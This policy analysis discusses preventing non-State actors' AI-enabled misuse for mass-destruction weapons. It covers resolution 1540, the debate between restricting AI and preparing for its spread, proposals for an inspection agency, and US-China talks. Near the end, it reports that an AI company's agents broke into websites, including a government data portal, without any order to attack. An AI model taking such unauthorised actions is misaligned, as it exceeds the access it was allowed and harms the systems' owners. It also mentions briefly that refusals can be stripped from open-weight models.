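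A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which AI can't supply. For biological weapons, AI can suggest proteins or toxins and help a novice find equipment, but someone still has to grow the organisms and keep them alive and effective until they are released. AI has little training data on that last step, because it has few civilian uses. For chemical weapons, AI may help chemists find ways to make a poison without controlled ingredients, but the old methods often work well enough that an attacker has little reason to try a new one.

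Bajema and Zarka expect capable States to gain more from AI than armed groups, because States have their own data and experts. Armed groups would mostly depend on public models, whose mistakes they might not recognise. Many of the specialists thought that a group that needed AI for basic technical questions probably couldn't put the answers into practice. The paper also criticises studies that consider what AI makes possible but not whether anyone wants to do it. Few groups have seriously pursued these weapons. Guns and ordinary bombs are easier to get and control.

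Bajema and Zarka's assessment is informed opinion rather than measurement. They relied on specialists because there are hardly any real cases to study, and they chose people who advise or support governments. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices fits their view, since it found at most a modest benefit. But both studies predate much more capable models. Bajema and Zarka warned that their assessment could change quickly, particularly if AI and robots together take over more of the hands-on work.

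If they are right, the physical controls in resolution 1540 still address the hardest parts of making a weapon. VCDNP's *UNSCR 1540* mentions AI as one of several new challenges and argues for fully implementing the existing resolution in every country. Better locks on laboratories would work against a group whichever AI model it used, but they would do less against a new toxin made from unlisted ingredients.

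### Reading the existing text to include AI

The easiest way to extend the resolution is to interpret it broadly, which doesn't require a new Security Council vote. A government could tell its exporters that "technology" includes software and model weights, and tell its prosecutors that knowingly adapting a model for a group that wants a biological weapon counts as assistance.

The Council has given this approach some encouragement. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee* reports that resolution 2663, from November 2022, calls on States to "take into account" how advances in science and technology affect their work on resolution 1540. The 1540 Committee could explain in a voluntary guide, like its recent one on export controls, how this applies to AI.

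A guide to interpreting the resolution would need the agreement of committee members who already argue about how much their experts may do. Without one, governments would probably interpret the resolution differently, and a company could sell from whichever country had the narrowest interpretation. No reasonable interpretation would cover cyberattacks or drones carrying ordinary explosives.

Punzi wants the Council to expand the resolution's scope explicitly and add guidelines for applying it. She suggests that AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, for example by producing disinformation that destabilises a society. That is too broad, at least for resolution 1540, which covers three kinds of weapon that treaties and export lists describe in detail. Officials would have no comparable way to tell dangerous disinformation from ordinary disinformation.

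### Adding AI to national control lists

A government can add AI to its national control list without anyone else's approval. If a listed tool could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, it meets resolution 1540's definition of "related materials", so the State must secure it as well as control its export. For a closed model with dangerous biological abilities, this could mean tracking every copy of the weights and protecting them from theft. The American control on model weights might have created this duty if the United States had ever enforced it.

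The Council did not make clear whether one country's list creates duties for others. Most governments would surely say it doesn't, since otherwise the United States could change every other country's obligations by updating its own regulations.

A harder problem is that governments have no agreed list of dangerous AI. Officials can name a bacterium or specify the volume of a fermenter, but a model's danger depends on what it has learned and how people use it. The amount of computing power used in training is a common proxy for danger. A limit of 10^26 operations would cover the largest language models but miss biological design tools, which take far less computing power to train. In 2023 an American executive order, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower at 10^23 operations. Even that threshold doesn't separate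 tools for designing vaccines from tools for designing toxins, because the same tool can often do both.

Many countries would also struggle to enforce such an entry. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), a report on a workshop about technology and these weapons, notes that many governments in the Global South still take little part in the discussion. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, officials stressed that lists and licensing procedures are not enough if authorities apply them badly. UNODA has proposed an AI tool to help national authorities identify controlled items, and is looking for partners and funding. The tool could help an inspector recognise a chemical or a machine, but it would not determine which AI models to list.

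### A new resolution on AI and non-State actors

A new resolution could cover what resolution 1540 leaves out, including cyberattacks and armed drones, and it would bind all 193 member States at once. It could, for example, require governments to prosecute people who use AI for terrorism and to make developers of the most capable models guard the weights. As a reason not to wait for a treaty, its supporters could point to the talks on autonomous weapons, which have produced none after years.

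The Security Council couldn't simply copy resolution 1540 for AI. The 2004 resolution requires States to prohibit non-State actors from possessing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nearly every AI company is a non-State actor, so the same rule for AI would outlaw most of the industry. A workable resolution would have to prohibit harmful purposes instead, which are harder to prove than possession. Resolution 1540 could also build on treaties covering all three kinds of weapon and on international agencies with nuclear and chemical inspectors, and AI has no equivalent of either.

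Many governments would object to 15 States making law on AI for the other 178. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes even the 2004 resolution as "not easily adopted". India and Pakistan were among the States that questioned the Council's right to legislate, although Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour. Defenders of the resolution can reply that the danger was urgent and that each State still wrote its own laws. The objection would be stronger for AI, because States disagree much more about the danger and many already resent limits on access.

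The veto is a more immediate obstacle. The permanent members gave up little by adopting resolution 1540 in 2004, since it did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals, whereas duties on AI developers would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. A resolution that only condemned terrorists' use of AI would be more likely to pass but would add little to existing counter-terrorism law.

No State or UN body seems to have publicly proposed a new resolution of this kind or an extension of resolution 1540 to AI. Members mentioned rapid technological change at the Council's March 2026 briefing, but UNODA's account of it includes no such proposal. UN bodies have concentrated on research and training. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025) describes a project with British universities on how new technologies could help or hinder the resolution. UNICRI's *Fourth issue of 1540 Compass* covers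 similar questions, including the role of AI in the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-State actors.

The next good opportunity for a proposal is the comprehensive review, which the committee must hold before December 2027 (United Nations, 2022). The committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, and Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes the negotiations that renewed it as difficult, although the final vote was unanimous. A government that raised AI in the review would risk reopening those arguments, so it might prefer to start with a voluntary guide.

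## Whether to restrict access to AI or prepare for its spread

Governments can try to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors, or prepare for when those actors have it. Most people who write about AI proliferation want some of both. They disagree about how long restrictions can work and what their downsides are, and therefore about where governments should put most of their effort.

### The argument for restricting access

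The argument for non-proliferation has four premises: that some AI capabilities would let a small group do great harm, that few organisations have these capabilities now, that controls can delay their spread, and that governments and companies can use the delay to make people safer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to lead Google; and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They think major powers can deter one another from a reckless race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They don't trust deterrence to work on terrorists and small pariah states, because these are less predictable, so they want to limit what these actors can do.

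Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, as an example of harm by a small group. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 despite the cult's limited expertise. They argue that a similar group with step-by-step guidance from AI could do far more damage, especially with a self-spreading pathogen. They add that some models without safeguards already outperformed experts on virology tests. Test scores are limited evidence of whether a novice could do the laboratory work, and the 2025 trial found at most a modest benefit.

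They also offer a rule for deciding which dual-use technologies to restrict. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, it should spread widely. If it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe, governments should limit it. If it helps attackers but the harm would stay local, whether to restrict it is debatable.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often helps attackers more than defenders. A vaccine takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Power and water companies may run software with known flaws for years, because they can't interrupt service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. This delay, known as patch lag, is much shorter for a product such as the Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates.

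Hendrycks and colleagues hope to restrict access to AI by controlling AI chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, most of them are in large data centres, and officials can count them, which they can't do with ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues also credit export controls with helping to make nuclear, chemical and biological disasters rare. That is plausible, though few groups have seriously tried to build such weapons. Their case depends least on others using the delay to prepare, because they expect defences to lag behind new threats, so the controls they want would have to last.

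### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. Inspectors would confirm the disposal of obsolete chips so that nobody could resell them. Chips could also need regular authorisation to keep working, or connect only to approved chips, which would make it harder to join smuggled ones into a large cluster.

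They want model weights protected against well-resourced terrorist groups and against employees who might leak a model because of their beliefs. They don't try to stop the most capable States from stealing weights, because that could take years and drive away foreign researchers. At most American AI companies, they say, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. They worry more about publication than about theft by a rival power, because published weights also reach terrorists, so they propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

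Hendrycks and colleagues' remaining measures apply to models that the public can use. Developers would combine trained refusals, filters and identity checks, as some already do, and governments would have to test these safeguards. If somebody used a model to cause major harm, the law would presume the developer partly responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to licensing because good practice changes every year and most regulators lack the expertise to keep up.

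### Toner's case for adaptation

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts much of this argument. In her 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some groups would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably prevent them. But she doesn't believe controls can prevent the spread of a dangerous capability for long.

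Her reason is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, even while the cost of building the best model rises. Suppose that training a model with a certain dangerous skill takes 10,000 chips this year, and that better methods and hardware cut the requirement by two-thirds every year. After four years about 120 chips would be enough, and after seven years about five. If a rule covered only clusters of 10,000 or more chips, developers could train such a model outside the rule from the second year on.

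Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. She thinks chip controls are more useful for limiting how many organisations can build the best models.

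Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when the first model with a dangerous skill appears and when malicious actors can get one. In that time, governments could train power and water companies to expect AI-driven attacks, pay for better security software, tighten checks on DNA orders, stockpile masks and expand disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity and offers these only as a sketch.

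Limited controls that postpone the spread of a skill can lengthen the buffer, and so can forecasts that give defenders earlier warning. For example, suppose power companies need 18 months to replace vulnerable software, and attackers can download a capable model six months after a closed model first shows the skill. If the companies start work when the closed model appears, they are exposed for 12 months. A control that delays the download by three months cuts this to nine, and adding a forecast that lets the companies start six months earlier cuts it to three.

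Her position is closer to non-proliferation than the title of her piece suggests. She supports holding back new capabilities temporarily, and she has found that many advocates of non-proliferation privately want only a delay of a year or two. She disagrees mainly with people who want lasting controls, and she interprets Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year earlier. It argued that restricting the technology becomes less feasible as more companies develop it, and that restrictions also block beneficial uses. It called adaptation a complement to controls, which seems a fairer description of Toner's proposal too.

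### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue that controls cannot delay the spread of AI for long, because many organisations already share their code, data and training methods. They go further and deny that AI generally favours attackers. In cybersecurity, they think automated searches for flaws tend to help defenders, who can examine their own systems and repair them first.

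They accept that terrorists may find AI useful for biological weapons, but they don't consider this risk specific to AI, any more than it is specific to the internet. They would rely on existing controls on materials and equipment.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on a model's safeguards because harm depends on context the model may not have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Similarly, each small task in the espionage campaign of 2025 looked legitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into preventing harm after the email leaves the model, through measures such as spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training.

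They also think non-proliferation creates new dangers. If a few companies supply every model, one flaw may expose thousands of products, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Restricting access also means fewer outside researchers can study the models closely. A government that relies on keeping models secret is also badly prepared if one leaks.

Instead, they want early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, reports of harmful incidents and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence. They also favour open model releases and wide access for defenders, though more cautiously, because they concede that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Their advice therefore depends partly on a forecast about how AI will develop.

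Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They pointed out that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, constant spending and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they expected controls to delay its spread by a few months at most. To stop it, a government would have to restrict open models and ordinary accounts, and keep tightening the rules as the technology improved.

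They cite encryption as a warning against restricting access. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The comparison helps their case less than they suggest, because encryption mainly protects people, so even the rule that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would let it spread. That rule may not allow the spread of a tool for designing pathogens.

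### Whether defences can be ready in time

The two sides agree about well-maintained software. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for Chrome, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from automated tools that have found software flaws faster than people for years. The tools were freely available, and defenders used them in routine testing. But those defenders were often software companies with security staff. A small hospital may know about a flaw and still be unable to replace the affected machine.

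AI may shorten some of these delays. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes "defensive AI" that learns what normal activity looks like and flags or contains anything unusual, from phishing emails to malicious DNA designs. Such a system could help a hospital that has nobody to watch its network at night, though not much if the hospital lacks backups and staff who know how to restore them.

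Biological threats are harder to prepare for. Many viruses still have no cure, and a pathogen can multiply while scientists look for one. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that might evade immune defences. Leading researchers have called for a halt to work towards creating them. Masks and disease monitoring would help against many pathogens, but they would not make it acceptable to create mirror bacteria.

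The most promising defence against biological attack is to check who orders synthetic DNA and dangerous materials. Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor all support these checks, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite them as a model for AI companies. The checks are a form of non-proliferation applied to materials instead of software, so the dispute over biology is largely about which of the two to control. Controlling materials is the better choice where a weapon requires a physical ingredient that officials can recognise.

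The speed of AI progress could undermine either plan. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would be able to do things the two assume AI can't. Toner admits that adaptation might well fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. But faster progress would also make a given dangerous skill cheap sooner, so it strengthens the case for a short, strict delay more than the case for permanent controls.

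Resilience is also politically difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested little in it, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. A president can restrict a company much more quickly than he can repair every school's computers. In a July 2026 RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson gave governments a more self-interested reason to spend the money. He argued that AI's value to a country depends on the benefits left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

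The measured lag of open-weight models, three to nine months, supports Toner's position over either alternative. It is too short for controls to be the main protection, or for most hospitals or power companies to prepare without a warning. A government could reasonably hold back the few capabilities that would be hardest to defend against, and begin the defensive work before anyone has them. Özcan and colleagues similarly want both safety assurances before powerful open releases and greater resilience in society.

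### What an AI bargain would offer

Governments that lack advanced AI also object that restrictions would let others decide what they may have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, addressed a similar complaint with a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and called for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and many other States complain that they haven't kept that promise.

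The General Assembly adopted two resolutions in 2024 that resemble the peaceful half of this bargain. The United States led one in March on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led another in July on building AI capacity in developing countries. Both passed without a vote. They encourage richer countries to help others with training, infrastructure and access, and they exclude military uses, but neither calls on the recipients to restrain anyone in return.

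An AI bargain would have to offer countries something they can't already get. Access to a decent model would not be enough, because anyone can download one for free. Computing power would be more attractive, as would early access to restricted tools for repairing software, expert help for hospitals and power companies, and a seat on the body that decides who counts as a trusted user. In return, governments could promise to protect any model weights held in their territory, check who rents large amounts of computing power, and prosecute people who knowingly supply a terrorist group.

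The nuclear bargain was easier to design because engineers can separate most peaceful uses of nuclear technology from military ones. A typical power station uses uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. A single general-purpose AI model can serve both peaceful and military uses. A supplier could remove some dangerous knowledge from the model or offer access through accounts, but the recipient might reasonably object that it was getting an inferior product that the supplier could switch off.

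Qi Haotian, one of four contributors to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* (January 2026), wants cooperation to help countries build capacity rather than exclude them from technology. He points out that developing countries may suffer more from AI-enabled crime and disinformation because they have fewer means of responding. This gives them good reason to want an agreement on restrictions, provided that help arrives at the same time.

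### An agency modelled on the nuclear one

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that States don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare records with what they find, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar authority for the most advanced AI projects, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that he favoured the idea but that only member States could create such an agency. His advisory body on AI did not recommend one in 2024, but it left the possibility open if the risks became more acute.

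An AI agency could count chips in data centres, examine records of large training runs and check how well developers guard their weights. But companies and armies would not want foreign inspectors to read their code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read the code on site and report only whether the project followed the rules. They call the idea speculative, and both sides would first have to trust the inspecting system.

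It would also be hard to decide what counts as a violation. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a dangerous model. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, doubts that verification would be easy, because computers and biological laboratories are not confined to large, distinctive sites like those that make other weapons easier to monitor. He notes that States have never managed to agree on an inspection system for the treaty against biological weapons.

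The United States opposes global governance of AI through the UN, and without US participation an agency would have no access to most of the world's largest AI data centres. Some American commentators reject the nuclear model. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons and won't rein in AI. The first claim is too harsh, because nine States have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, and no armed group is known to have one.

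For non-State misuse, the main drawback is that inspectors would visit a few dozen very large data centres and would not reach an extremist cell using a downloaded model. The agency could still make theft of weights less likely, and it could enforce a ban on publishing the most dangerous ones if States agreed to it.

### Sharing reports of misuse

Shared incident reporting would require far less trust than inspections. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes that the United States and China share information about people who have tried to misuse AI models, including examples of their requests, patterns in their behaviour, what they seemed to want and who they might be. An investigator in one country might then recognise a method that a developer in the other had already seen.

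People on both sides of the argument about restrictions support sharing information about AI threats or incidents. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments and AI companies to share intelligence about threats. Narayanan and Kapoor favour mandatory reports of harmful incidents, partly because researchers know very little about how malicious actors use AI. Existing databases depend on news stories, so they miss incidents that journalists don't hear about or don't find interesting.

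Qi compares such a system to global public health, in which laboratories, governments and international organisations warn one another about outbreaks. But a company that reports how criminals used its model may expose itself to lawsuits, especially if the law presumes it partly responsible, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Governments may also fear that a report will reveal how they found the attacker. To work, the system would have to limit how anyone can use the reports, and even then companies might disclose only what makes them look good.

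### Talks between the United States and China

The essays by Chan, O'Hanlon, Qi and Zheng Lefeng grew out of unofficial talks that Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since October 2019. All four think that the United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. CISS followed in March 2026 with its own report, *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors*, which also considers measures at home and abroad.

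Besides exchanging information, Chan wants common guidelines for what models should refuse to do in hacking, chemistry and biology. Otherwise a malicious user can choose whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. He also proposes an emergency channel. If a criminal group attacked an American power company and made the attack seem to come from China, officials who could talk within minutes would have a better chance of preventing retaliation against the wrong country.

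Qi recommends starting with small, specific steps, such as parallel safeguards for chemical and biological requests and joint exercises with imaginary scenarios. Zheng thinks cooperation between two countries is necessary but not enough, and wants them to take agreed limits to the UN and clarify what every State must do to prevent misuse. O'Hanlon supports Chan's measures but doubts that they will be enough while the major powers are preparing to use advanced technology against each other.

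The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without substantive results. Later that year, their presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement Zheng considers largely symbolic. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026.

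Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

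According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Trump and Xi planned to discuss the incident channel again at the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. Stephen Wu, an investment manager, said the channel's value would depend on who staffs each end and what counts as an incident, which could be a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted the day before the summit that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

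The channel could be useful even if it is defined narrowly. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal, without anyone ordering an attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid the same way, the US government would urgently need to explain that it was an accident. The same telephone line could carry a warning about a terrorist group, but public descriptions of the channel don't present non-State misuse as its main purpose.

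Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. An agreement on testing is more realistic, though its effect on armed groups would depend on what happens when a model fails the test. Users of open-weight models could also remove any refusals the two governments agree on. Bessent spoke of comparing tests and did not mention withholding weights. A promise not to publish models with expert-level virology skills would go further, but it would burden Chinese developers more than American ones that already keep their best models closed.
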